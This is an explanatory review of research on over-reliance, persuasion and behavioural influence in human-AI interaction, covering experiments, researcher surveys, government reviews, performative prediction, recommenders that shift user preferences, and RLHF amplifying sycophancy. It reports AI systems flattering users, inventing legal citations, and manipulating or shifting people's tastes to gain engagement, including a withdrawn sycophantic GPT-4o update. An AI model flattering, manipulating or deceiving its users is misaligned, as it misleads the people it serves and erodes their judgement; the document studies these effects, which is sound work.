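# Over-reliance, persuasion and behavioural influence in human-AI interaction: what has been studied and what has not

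## What over-reliance, persuasion and behavioural influence mean

Over-reliance, persuasion and behavioural influence are ways an AI system can affect the people who use it. Over-reliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, or giving AI a task that should not be delegated. Persuasion means using communication, fairly or unfairly, to change what someone believes or does. Behavioural influence is the broadest term and covers any effect of an AI system on what people do, whether or not anyone intended it. Most current research concerns chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn to write text from very large amounts of existing text.

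In August 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said its models had more than one billion active users (CTV News, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users the same month (SiliconANGLE, *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026). Among a billion users, a harm that affected one in ten thousand would affect 100,000 people.

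A New York lawsuit is a clear example of over-reliance. In early 2023 Steven Schwartz, a litigator with about thirty years' experience, used ChatGPT to research a brief against the airline Avianca and cited court decisions that the chatbot had invented. According to Judge Castel's 2023 order in *Mata v. Avianca*, Schwartz searched for the full text of one decision, could not find it, and still cited it. He assumed it was unpublished or hard to access. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. Such filings have continued. In September 2026 New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer $5,000 over invented witnesses in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* (2026).

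*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that illustrates persuasion. Before the 2024 US presidential election, about 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by around 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Roughly a third of the shift remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai's (2025) commentary on the experiment, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

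Behavioural influence can be more private. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. In about fifty instances, people had sent a romantic interest, former partner or relative a message that the chatbot had drafted or coached, and many regretted it immediately, using phrases such as "It wasn't me". The chatbot had influenced what these users did without talking them into a false belief, and the messages may have contained no factual errors. The terms overlap, since one could also call this over-reliance on the ground that people should do this task themselves.

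### Reliance, trust and dependence

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, follow earlier work in treating over-reliance as behaviour rather than a feeling or an attitude. Trust is a state of mind, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable because one expects good things of the other party. It makes reliance more likely, but people also rely on a system to save time or effort. A questionnaire about trust therefore does not measure over-reliance, since someone in a hurry may paste in an answer they half doubt, and someone who trusts a chatbot may still check every figure.

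Under-reliance is the opposite error, where a person rejects or ignores correct AI output. Experiments need to count both errors, because a person who rejects everything never over-relies but also gets no benefit from the system. They typically do this by giving people advice that the researchers already know to be right or wrong.

Under this definition, whether an act counts as over-reliance depends on whether the output was wrong, which the person often cannot know at the time. Someone who always follows a system that is right 99 times in 100 will over-rely in one case out of 100, but may still be following the best policy available to them. Ibrahim and colleagues also define over-reliance more loosely, as relying on a model beyond its capabilities. This looser definition is harder to score, and it concerns the habit of consulting the model at all rather than the response to a single answer.

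One explanation for over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output and discount evidence against it. Schwartz's failed search was such evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, traces the bias partly to mental shortcuts, in which people overlook signs of an error or assume that the machine knows better than they do.

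Over-reliance happens in a single instance, whereas dependence builds up as a person comes to use AI in place of their own judgement or learning. Either can occur without the other. A person who has a chatbot write all their letters depends on it, but is not over-relying on it if the letters are good. A first-time user who believes a citation the chatbot made up is over-relying on it before any dependence has developed.

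Long dependence on AI may lead to deskilling, the loss of an ability because AI does the task instead. This is not always harmful. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Ibrahim and colleagues accept a similar point about calculators, which are highly reliable and replace only the narrow skill of mental arithmetic. They argue that language models are different because the models still make mistakes in reasoning, writing and judgement, and users who have lost those abilities are badly placed to notice.

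### What language models changed

Much of this vocabulary is older than chatbots. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted failures in the use of automation into misuse (relying on it too much) and disuse (relying on it too little). In AI policy, "misuse" now usually means malicious use. Studies of aviation and monitoring tasks found that operators missed problems that an automated system had failed to flag, and acted on incorrect advice from it. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey used the term "algorithm aversion" for the opposite failing. People may ignore accurate recommendations, for instance because they have seen the system make mistakes. Both findings can hold because how far people follow a machine varies with the task, the interface and whether they are accountable for the result. Early experience with a system also strongly affects how people use it later.

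Earlier research dealt mainly with tasks that had a clear standard of correctness. That approach suits language models poorly. They write fluent, often confident prose that reads much the same whether the content is sound or invented. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users mistake this fluency and confidence for reliability, especially because the models are poor at conveying how uncertain their answers are. An answer can also be partly right. If a page of medical advice contains nine sound sentences and one dangerous one, a reader who follows only the sound ones has relied on it properly, but scoring the whole answer as "accepted" or "rejected" cannot record this.

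Language models also tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. This is partly because of how developers train chat models. They first train a model on a large body of text, then collect people's ratings of its replies and train a second model to predict those ratings. They then train the first model further using the predicted ratings as a reward, today alongside other methods. This makes highly rated replies more frequent, including some that people rate highly because they are pleasing.

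Some questions people bring to chatbots have no correct answer, such as whether to leave a partner or who was to blame in a quarrel. An observer cannot show that the reply was wrong, so over-reliance in the narrow sense is hard to establish. Sharma and colleagues instead use the person's own values as the standard. Their measure, disempowerment potential, rates how far a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, whether or not it did. Their example of distorted action is someone who wants to protect a forest and, short of time, asks an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates their position, they have acted against their values even though they never changed their mind. A transcript seldom shows what the user did next, so it can usually support only a judgement about potential.

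### Persuasion and manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that almost any AI system that interacts with people will influence them, and that many systems are useful because they do. Influence alone therefore cannot be the problem, and the difficulty is in distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable influence.

Writers disagree about how broadly to define persuasion. Some restrict it to rational argument, while others include threats and force. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) takes a position in between, using the term to cover rational persuasion, manipulation and mixtures of the two. Rational persuasion offers evidence and arguments that the other person can examine. Manipulation is influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding. Bengio and colleagues define manipulation similarly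 and add that researchers disagree about how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Developers who want to test a model for manipulation therefore have to choose a criterion.

One way to identify manipulation is to look for concealment. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as often covert, obscuring the influencer's intentions or exploiting weaknesses in how people make judgements. But a target may recognise emotional blackmail and still give in. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) reports this objection to the related view that manipulation is a kind of trickery, along with the cases of charm and peer pressure.

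Another approach counts influence as manipulation if it bypasses reason. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that makes someone feel guilty until they donate to charity. It also reports that critics find the test too narrow, because charm and peer pressure can be manipulative but do not seem to bypass reason. The test may also be too broad. Graphic pictures of smoking's effects on the body arguably bypass deliberation, but it is far from obvious that such health warnings are manipulative. *Alignment of Language Agents* adopted a broad definition and acknowledged that it can cover sad stories and jokes.

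The definitions also differ on intent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) refers to deliberately subverting honesty, transparency and autonomy, while *Alignment of Language Agents* requires no intent. The definition without intent is easier to apply to software. A tester can read what a model wrote and measure its effect on people, but there is no agreed method for determining whether the model acted deliberately.

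Philosophers also disagree about what follows once an act counts as manipulation. On moralised accounts, the fact that an act is manipulative is always a reason against it, whereas non-moralised accounts require a further argument for that conclusion. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes both and adds that rational persuasion can do harm even when it respects a person's autonomy.

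The tests of fair persuasion lead to different conclusions about the voter experiment. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release, the participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and the researchers had told the model to be respectful and fact-based. By the test of concealment, this looks like fair persuasion. Yet some of the chatbot's claims were inaccurate, and David Rand, a senior author, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". The chatbot also used personalisation, which means fitting a message to what the sender knows about the recipient, a method used by both good teachers and fraudsters. A shift of 2 or 3 points does not show how much of it came from fair means.

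### How an experiment isolates an effect

To know how much an AI system changed someone, one would have to know what that person would have thought or done without it. Nobody can observe this directly, since the person either had the conversation or did not. A randomised experiment gets round the difficulty by comparing groups. Researchers let chance decide who receives the intervention and who goes into a control group. With enough participants, the groups will be alike on average in age, politics and temperament, and in things that nobody thought to measure. If they then differ by more than chance would readily produce, the intervention is the likely cause. Researchers call the difference the treatment effect:

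treatment effect = average outcome with the intervention − average outcome in the control group

Suppose 50 in every 100 people who talked to a chatbot say they would sign a petition, compared with 46 in every 100 who did not talk to one. The treatment effect is 4 percentage points. This is an average, so the chatbot may not have changed most people's answers.

"Points" can mean different things in published figures. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that most of its AI messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points relative to control conditions. These points measure movement along an attitude scale, not the share of voters who changed sides. Lin and colleagues report voting intentions, which are closer to votes. Participants who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were about 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than those who talked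 to the pro-Trump one, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.8 to 4.4. This figure combines the effects of two chatbots persuading people in opposite directions. Among those who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, the likelihood of choosing Harris was about 2.1 points higher after the conversation than before it.

All of these are attitude outcomes, meaning what people say they think or would do. Behavioural outcomes are what researchers observe people doing, such as giving money or voting. Even when a study randomly assigns participants, an effect on attitudes does not establish an effect on behaviour. A randomised online study also differs from an election campaign, where, as Vargiu and Nai point out, people hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them.

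Conversation logs come from real life but have no control group. The people in them chose to talk to a chatbot and chose the topic, and some did so at a bad moment. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in user feedback after May 2025, at about the time Anthropic released new models. They do not attribute the increase to the models, because the mix of people who send feedback, or how much those people trust AI, may have changed.

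Surveys have a similar weakness. If heavy users of companion chatbots report more loneliness, the chatbots may have made them lonely, or lonely people may use chatbots more. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which existing vulnerabilities led people to use chatbots more.

An incident report can clearly establish the cause of a single event, as with Schwartz's invented decisions. But nobody files a report when a lawyer checks his citations, so a collection of incident reports can't be used to calculate a rate or make a comparison. A company could obtain a treatment effect from its own logs by randomly assigning users to one of two versions of a chatbot. That would be an experiment, with the logs used to measure the outcome.

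## How much research exists and why little of it involves people

Most published safety tests of AI systems involve no users. A typical test sends a model a list of prompts and scores the replies. This can show that a model gives wrong medical advice, but not whether anyone would follow it.

### Counting the evaluations

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) contains the count of safety evaluations that researchers still cite, and sorts the evaluations into three layers. The capability layer covers the model on its own, chiefly what it produces. The human-interaction layer covers effects on the model's users, including over-reliance. The systemic layer covers effects on institutions, the economy and the environment, some of which appear only once many people use a system. To test for false information, for example, a tester could check how often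 a model makes false statements, whether readers believe them, and whether trust in public media falls.

The team gathered every evaluation applied to a generative AI system that its members and reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. Most were in the capability layer, and the team called evaluations in the other two layers "rare". Three-quarters of the evaluations dealt with text. The team found 83 evaluations of how models represent social groups, but a pronounced shortage of evaluations for harms to human autonomy, such as when a chatbot gains someone's trust and nudges them into unsafe behaviour. AI companies mainly published capability tests when they announced new models, which probably explains part of the imbalance.

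This count depended on what one group of researchers happened to know, and it gave a set of prompts the same weight as an experiment with thousands of people. No later count by layer seems to exist. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) draws on other reviews and describes a similar pattern without giving totals. Most evaluations scored single replies to prompts that researchers had written. Those with human subjects or longer conversations were mostly red teaming, in which testers play attackers and try to make a system misbehave. Red teaming does not measure how a system affects ordinary users.

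In the neighbouring field of fake news, Bengio and colleagues' 2025 safety report cites a systematic review of 99 studies, only eight of which tried to measure direct impacts.

Leaving people out of research can send a whole field in the wrong direction. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) gives the example of explainable AI. Researchers built tools to show why a model had reached its answer, assuming that people who could see the reasons would make better decisions. Later experiments found that explanations can increase over-reliance and lead to worse decisions.

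### What AI researchers think of studies with people

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 to find out why such studies are scarce. They defined human research as collecting data directly from people, for instance through interviews, surveys, experiments or fieldwork, so analysing an existing dataset did not count. Among the survey respondents, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 sociotechnical work (which studies technology together with its social setting), 25 governance and 10 normative work such as ethics.

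Respondents rated how often they did various kinds of research involving people and how much they would value doing them. In every discipline, they valued this research more than they practised it. Sociotechnical researchers did more of it, and wanted to do more, than technical or governance researchers. Across the sample, respondents were keener on studies in real settings than on laboratory studies. The group of normative researchers was too small for the statistical comparisons.

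The survey also presented four risk scenarios, including skill erosion, biased decisions and human extinction. For each one, respondents rated the usefulness of methods that involve people, such as trying out a safeguard with users, and methods that don't, such as building an automated benchmark. Sociotechnical researchers rated the methods involving people 0.74 points higher on average. Technical researchers also leaned towards these methods, at least for serious present-day risks, but their preference was 0.32 points smaller. The governance group's preference was 0.24 points smaller than that of sociotechnical researchers, a difference that could be due to chance. The preference was generally weaker for risks that were less serious or further off.

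Some of the doubts interviewees raised were about quality. One governance researcher called existing trials of human-AI interaction "really methodologically poorly designed and not controlled". Another interviewee objected to how studies define and measure trust in AI. These are good reasons to run better studies, and Bo and colleagues themselves warn against "human-washing", their term for adding participants to a project for show. Other doubts had more to do with habit and status. Some researchers disliked the messiness of data from people. One theorist avoided human studies because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "woman" research.

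The sample probably overstates the field's support for research with people. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly among people who had attended the 2026 meeting of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI, and added others through social media and searches for authors. The conference brings several disciplines together, so it may attract technical researchers who are already open to other methods. Those who volunteered for an interview were likely to be interested in human research already, and few respondents worked in industry. Bo and colleagues all do research with people themselves. They argue, plausibly, that including the missing sceptics would have made the differences between disciplines larger, but a survey recruited this way can't show what share of the field values human studies.

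### Time, money and participants

The answers about barriers are less affected by this bias, since people who want to run human studies are well placed to know what stopped them. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), respondents rated lack of time at 2.6, lack of funding at 2.3 and lack of participants at 1.8. They rated doubts about whether human research is useful or robust at only 1.2, and worries about careers at 0.93. Technical and governance researchers each rated uncertainty about methods at 1.9, compared with 0.87 for sociotechnical researchers. Technical researchers also rated complying with ethics rules at 1.6, higher than the other groups did.

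One interviewee dropped a planned neuroscience study of human-AI interaction, estimated to cost $300,000, after losing a grant. Another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Each figure comes from one person, and neuroscience studies are expensive; an online questionnaire would cost far less. Time also matters. One researcher described a colleague who, in the middle of a large human study, wanted to go back to benchmarks, where a few months' work yields a good result.

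Finding the right people is also difficult. One interviewee had to recruit several times because scammers kept posing as qualified participants, and interviewees who study health struggled to reach doctors and patients. A field study can take ten times as long and still be smaller, because it depends on building a partnership with an organisation. Students and paid online workers are much easier to recruit, which helps explain why so many experiments use them. Simulated users, which are programs that play the human side of a conversation, are attractive for the same reasons.

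Junior researchers also need a supervisor's support, and some did not have it. One doctoral student planned to "shoehorn in" the questions they cared about while keeping the thesis looking like ordinary AI research. Companies have money and users, but interviewees doubted that company research was neutral. Both companies and non-profits often lack a formal ethics board to approve studies involving people.

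### The gaps that official reviews list

A policy manager at a non-profit told Bo and colleagues that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet." Two large 2026 reviews for governments are more measured but identify many of the same gaps.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, notes that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in people's dealings with AI, and that it is hard to assess in practice. The report describes autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, which requires values that are really one's own, the freedom to act on them, and the competence to understand and plan. One of these can improve while another declines. For example, someone who lets a chatbot plan every trip may get exactly the holidays they want while getting worse at planning. Whether a study recorded a gain or a loss in autonomy would then depend on whether it measured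 satisfied wishes or tested planning.

Outside researchers also have little access to records of how people use chatbots and companion apps, because the companies hold them. Few studies follow people for long, especially heavy users and people who treat a chatbot as a companion. Without long-term studies, it is hard to distinguish a short adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change in how someone makes decisions.

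Ethics limits what researchers can test. Informed consent requires telling participants what will happen, but manipulation works partly by keeping people unaware. A realistic test would also have to involve something that matters to the participant, such as their savings or a close relationship, so successful manipulation could harm them. Researchers can use milder topics and explain the deception afterwards, but they then learn less about serious manipulation. Researchers ran one unauthorised experiment on Reddit users without asking for their consent.

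The second review comes from a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly established in 2025. The United Nations released the panel's first findings on 1 July 2026 and expects a full report in 2027. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) describes the evidence about effects on people as "snapshots", such as engagement figures, documented harms and case studies. This evidence does not show the "cumulative trajectory", or how effects build up. The report adds that the path from individual conversations to effects on society is poorly understood. Even a reliable estimate of how much one chat influences one voter would not predict an election, because voters also influence each other.

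The panel concludes that evaluators should test the whole system as people use it, including its tools, its setting and its users. The earlier review agrees, but this adds less support than an independent source would, because Yoshua Bengio led that review and co-chairs the panel, which also cites it. The two differ on whether AI systems are equally good at instilling true and false beliefs. The review lists this as an open question, while the panel states that false claims proved just as persuasive as true ones.

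### How experts rank over-reliance

Research priorities depend partly on how serious people think a risk is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 AI risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

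Of the 24 risks, "overreliance & unsafe use" came eighth when all the experts picked the three that most concerned them for the next five years, but twentieth by expected severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise but could name any risk as a concern, so well-publicised risks from outside their field may have come to mind more easily. The severity scale may also have missed some of what worried them.

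The second explanation is persuasive because of how the scale worked. Its top level meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. It covered ten areas of harm, including physical injury, privacy and democratic norms, but not loss of skill or independent judgement. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that security disasters may be easier to picture on such a scale than gradual social change. A funder who ranked risks by these severity ratings alone would put over-reliance near the bottom, partly because of what the scale measured.

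Although over-reliance came twentieth, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical steps against it. These estimates come from risk specialists, who may be more worried than other experts. The ranking for over-reliance is also little guide to concern about persuasion, which the study placed under other headings. "Disinformation & influence" came third among the top concerns. The experts also rated "dangerous capabilities" as one of the most severe risks, and the definition they were given for it included persuasion and manipulation.

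### Why findings age quickly

Even a well-funded study may be published after people have stopped using the system it tested. Researchers have to design the study, get ethical approval, recruit participants, analyse the results and find a publisher. Lin and colleagues, for example, published their voter experiment the year after the election it concerned. Developers release new models every few months and can change a chatbot without changing its name.

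In AIhub's *Governing the rise of interactive AI will require behavioral insights* (2026), Yulu Pi, a researcher at the University of Duisburg-Essen, points out that a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a second team may not be able to give its participants the same experience even with the same model. Pi also notes that most laboratory studies last hours or weeks, whereas people use these systems for months or years. Longer studies would better reflect this use, but the system is more likely to be updated while they run. If a companion app changes in the third month of a six-month study, comparing its users with people who did not use it still measures the app's overall effect, but does not show which version caused it.

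A measurement of how often a model makes mistakes, or how persuasive it is, may be out of date within a year, but a finding about people can still hold after the system used to obtain it has been replaced. For example, researchers first documented automation bias in older automated systems, and Bengio and colleagues report that it persists with newer AI tools.

Testing many models at once also helps, because it can reveal a trend. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of 17 models in which persuasiveness rose by about 1.8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. Such an estimate gives some idea of how persuasive the next model will be, although the trend may not continue. Pi proposes "living" evidence reviews, which researchers update as new results arrive.

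### Which questions are still little studied

The claim that human studies are rare is itself ageing. Bo and colleagues repeated it in August 2026 and cited the 2023 count, but they also noted a recent rise in research with people, including large experiments on emotional reliance and sycophancy from 2025 and 2026. Bengio and colleagues list seven experiments on persuasion and related effects, which they describe as a representative sample:

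| Topic | Participants | Contact with AI output |
|---|---:|---|
| Policy issues | 76,977 | Two or more turns of conversation |
| Policy issues | 25,982 | A fixed text |
| Political propaganda | 8,221 | A fixed text |
| Conspiracy theories | 2,190 | Three turns |
| Writing about social media with AI suggestions | 1,506 | 5 minutes |
| Trivia questions | 1,242 | Two or more turns |
| Sabotage (an AI causing errors in people's work) | 108 | 30 minutes |

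Together these experiments had about 116,000 participants, two-thirds of them in the largest one. Researchers have done a fair amount of experimental work on how a short text or chat affects people's stated political opinions, and on whether people accept wrong suggestions in controlled tasks, including medical diagnosis.

The longest contact with an AI reported in the list is half an hour, and that experiment had the fewest participants. Studies of persuasion generally measure attitudes. Researchers know much less about its effects on behaviour, or about persuasion outside experiments, where a message first has to reach its audience.

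There is even less evidence on lasting effects. Bengio and colleagues call research on AI use and critical thinking "nascent". Some studies of companion chatbots have found more loneliness among heavy users, while others have found less loneliness or no measurable harm. Researchers know least about what happens when AI influences millions of people at once. Bengio and colleagues regard the possible effects on society as highly speculative and say that researchers lack methods to detect or measure them.

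## Theory of how systems that predict people come to shape them

A system that predicts what people will click on, buy or approve of can change those people, even if nobody designed it to. Its predictions may affect what they see or are offered, and it may score better once their tastes become easier to satisfy. If its developers train it on users' approval, it may learn to flatter or deceive those users. Most of the support for these ideas comes from mathematics and simulations, which can show that an effect is possible but not how large or common it is among real users.

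### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction about a person can influence the outcome it is supposed to predict. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative. In their example, a bank judges a loan applicant to be risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. The influence can also make a prediction less accurate, as when software predicts crime in a place and police patrols there deter it.

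Machine learning usually assumes that the data come from a fixed source, and developers look for the model with the smallest average error on those data. Perdomo and colleagues drop this assumption. They write θ for the settings of a model, D(θ) for the data that the world produces once that model is in use, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's error on a single case Z. The quantity to keep small is then the performative risk:

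PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ)

The model appears twice in this definition, because changing it alters both the predictions and the behaviour that they will be checked against.

This leads to two standards for a good model. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, so that retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Stable and optimal models are generally different.

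An invented case, based on a coin-tossing example in the paper, shows why. A video app predicts what share of a group of users will watch cookery videos, and it promotes the videos more when the prediction is higher. If the app predicts 50%, 70% of the group watch, and every 10 points added to the prediction raise that share by 2 points. A prediction of 70% therefore leads 74% to watch. When the developers retrain the model, it predicts 74%, and 74.8% watch. With further retraining, the prediction settles at 75%, where it matches the share who watch. The app's records would then show a perfectly accurate model, even though the app's promotion helped produce the behaviour. *Performative Prediction* calls this stability, and *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) explains it as a case where the data that result from using a model cannot refute that model.

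The app can score better still by exaggerating. If it predicts about 83%, about 77% of the group watch. The prediction is nearly 7 points too high, yet the average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833, because behaviour further from 50–50 is easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring prediction almost never matches the outcome it brings about.

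Each round of retraining only fits the latest data, so retraining alone does not optimise for the exaggerated prediction. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the error measure is mathematically well behaved and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never reach a stable model. A stable model can still be poor, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which one is arbitrarily worse than the best model.

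The framework assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever it is used. People who grow bored, form habits or become suspicious do not fit this assumption. Perdomo and colleagues tested their results on a real dataset, but they modelled how people would respond to the predictions, so the test does not measure how strongly predictions change people.

### When a system gains by changing its users

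Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or articles to show someone, usually to increase engagement, such as clicks or viewing time. Suppose one of them earns 0.5 units of engagement per session by serving a user's present tastes. It could instead spend three sessions promoting material that the user likes less, earning 0.4 each time, until the user's tastes have shifted. After that it would earn 0.8 per session. Over ten sessions the totals are:

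serving present tastes: 10 × 0.5 = 5.0

shifting tastes: (3 × 0.4) + (7 × 0.8) = 6.8

A system that maximises engagement in the current session keeps serving the user's present tastes, because that yields 0.5 rather than 0.4. One that maximises the ten-session total shifts the user's tastes, despite the lower engagement at first. Both strategies have reached a total of 2.0 after four sessions, and shifting tastes produces more engagement over any longer period. The system can arrive at this strategy without being told to manipulate anyone. The totals don't measure whether the user is worse off, and they would be the same for a music service that introduced a listener to jazz and a news feed that made a reader angrier.

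In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out that a system judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve either by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict, including by driving off the unpredictable ones. They found that even when a recommender is made short-sighted to remove the incentive to change users, that incentive can return unnoticed.

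In one of their tests, a learning program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect in a game against its own previous choice. Defecting earned it half a point more in the current round but lost it a full point in the next. The program's reward counted only the current round, so defecting was the better choice, and ordinary short-sighted programs learned to defect. The researchers then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Programs that happened to cooperate avoided the later loss, so they scored well and the procedure copied them. Cooperation often spread, even though each program learned only from its immediate reward.

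In a simulated news service, the same procedure also made predictions more accurate but changed readers' interests faster and further. The team tried moving the programs between environments so that none would benefit from changes it had made, which worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. The researchers assumed that seeing an article increases interest in its topic, so the simulation doesn't measure how strongly real readers respond. It does suggest that a company could select for influence by accident. If the company tries several recommenders trained for short-term results and keeps the one with the most active users after a month, it selects for long-term effects that none of them was trained to seek.

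Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared short-sighted and planning recommenders, again with simulated users. They scored the items users chose by the users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. They also trained a planning recommender with a penalty for moving users' tastes away from the last two.

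| Tastes used to score the chosen items | Short-sighted | Planning | Planning, with penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The planning system produced the most engagement, but its recommendations had no value when judged by users' original tastes. The short-sighted system also shifted tastes, though less strongly. This second result qualifies the ten-session example. Only a system that plans ahead has an incentive to give up engagement now in order to change someone, but a system without that incentive can still change people.

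The penalty largely solved the problem in the simulation, but it reduced the planning system's engagement by about 30%, a loss that a company might not accept. Original tastes are also an imperfect standard, since people change their minds for good reasons, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a system should not try to keep tastes fixed. They designed the simulated users so that some tastes made behaviour more predictable, which ensured that planning would increase engagement. In 2022 they wrote that nobody had yet measured how far recommenders manipulate preferences in practice.

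### Training on approval

Chatbots raise a related problem, because developers train them partly on ratings of their replies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for such training.) Before the training, a model that meets a mistaken user will sometimes agree and sometimes correct the mistake. In an idealised form, the training shifts that balance as follows:

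new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is the strength of the training and the symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". Suppose that 30% of replies agree with the user's mistake, and that agreeing earns one point more than correcting. With β = 1 the share of agreeing replies rises to 54%, and with β = 2 it rises to 76%. If correcting earned the extra point instead, β = 1 would cut the share of agreeing replies to 14%. A slight preference in the ratings can therefore become a strong tendency in the model, in whichever direction the preference points. A model that never agrees with the mistake to begin with is unaffected, because there is nothing to amplify.

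Shapira and colleagues then tested whether real reward models, which predict people's ratings, favour replies that agree with a mistaken user or replies that correct the error. For each of many questions, the team generated 64 replies of each kind. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the team picked the highest-scoring of several replies, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. So the same training could make a chatbot more honest on most questions and more sycophantic on a large minority.

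The reason for the lean is less clear. Shapira and colleagues suggest that it may be stronger when people rate answers to their own questions, since they share the mistake, but they did not test this. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, provides some relevant evidence. It found only a weak preference for agreeable replies in three sets of human ratings. Ties were the most common result, and the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable. The preference was often strongest where the user was right, and so where agreeing was not sycophantic.

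The gap in favour of agreement varied widely between groups of raters. When a user made an unjustified moral or personal claim, the gap was 23.4 points among people voting on an open website, 3.4 points among paid workers asked to imagine they had written the question, and −2.3 points among raters recruited in five countries to represent diverse values. This pattern fits the suggestion that people favour agreement more when they rate their own conversations, but the groups also saw different questions and replies.

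Developers increasingly use AI models as raters too, but this does not necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy. The instructions did not mention sycophancy, yet the rules for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on rules that promoted these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% when the rules promoted the opposite values. The team picked these values because they were likely to have this effect. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some pushed towards sycophancy and others away from it.

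They found a larger effect without any training. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The results show that a chatbot's memory of its user can affect whether it corrects them, but not how often this happens in ordinary use, because the users were invented and the profiles fitted the questions closely.

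In April 2025, a ChatGPT update went wrong in the way the theory predicts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update, to its GPT-4o model, three days after releasing it because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI released it. The case does not isolate the effect of the ratings, because several things changed at once, but it shows that a trial measuring users' approval can miss a fault that users like.

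### From flattery to manipulation

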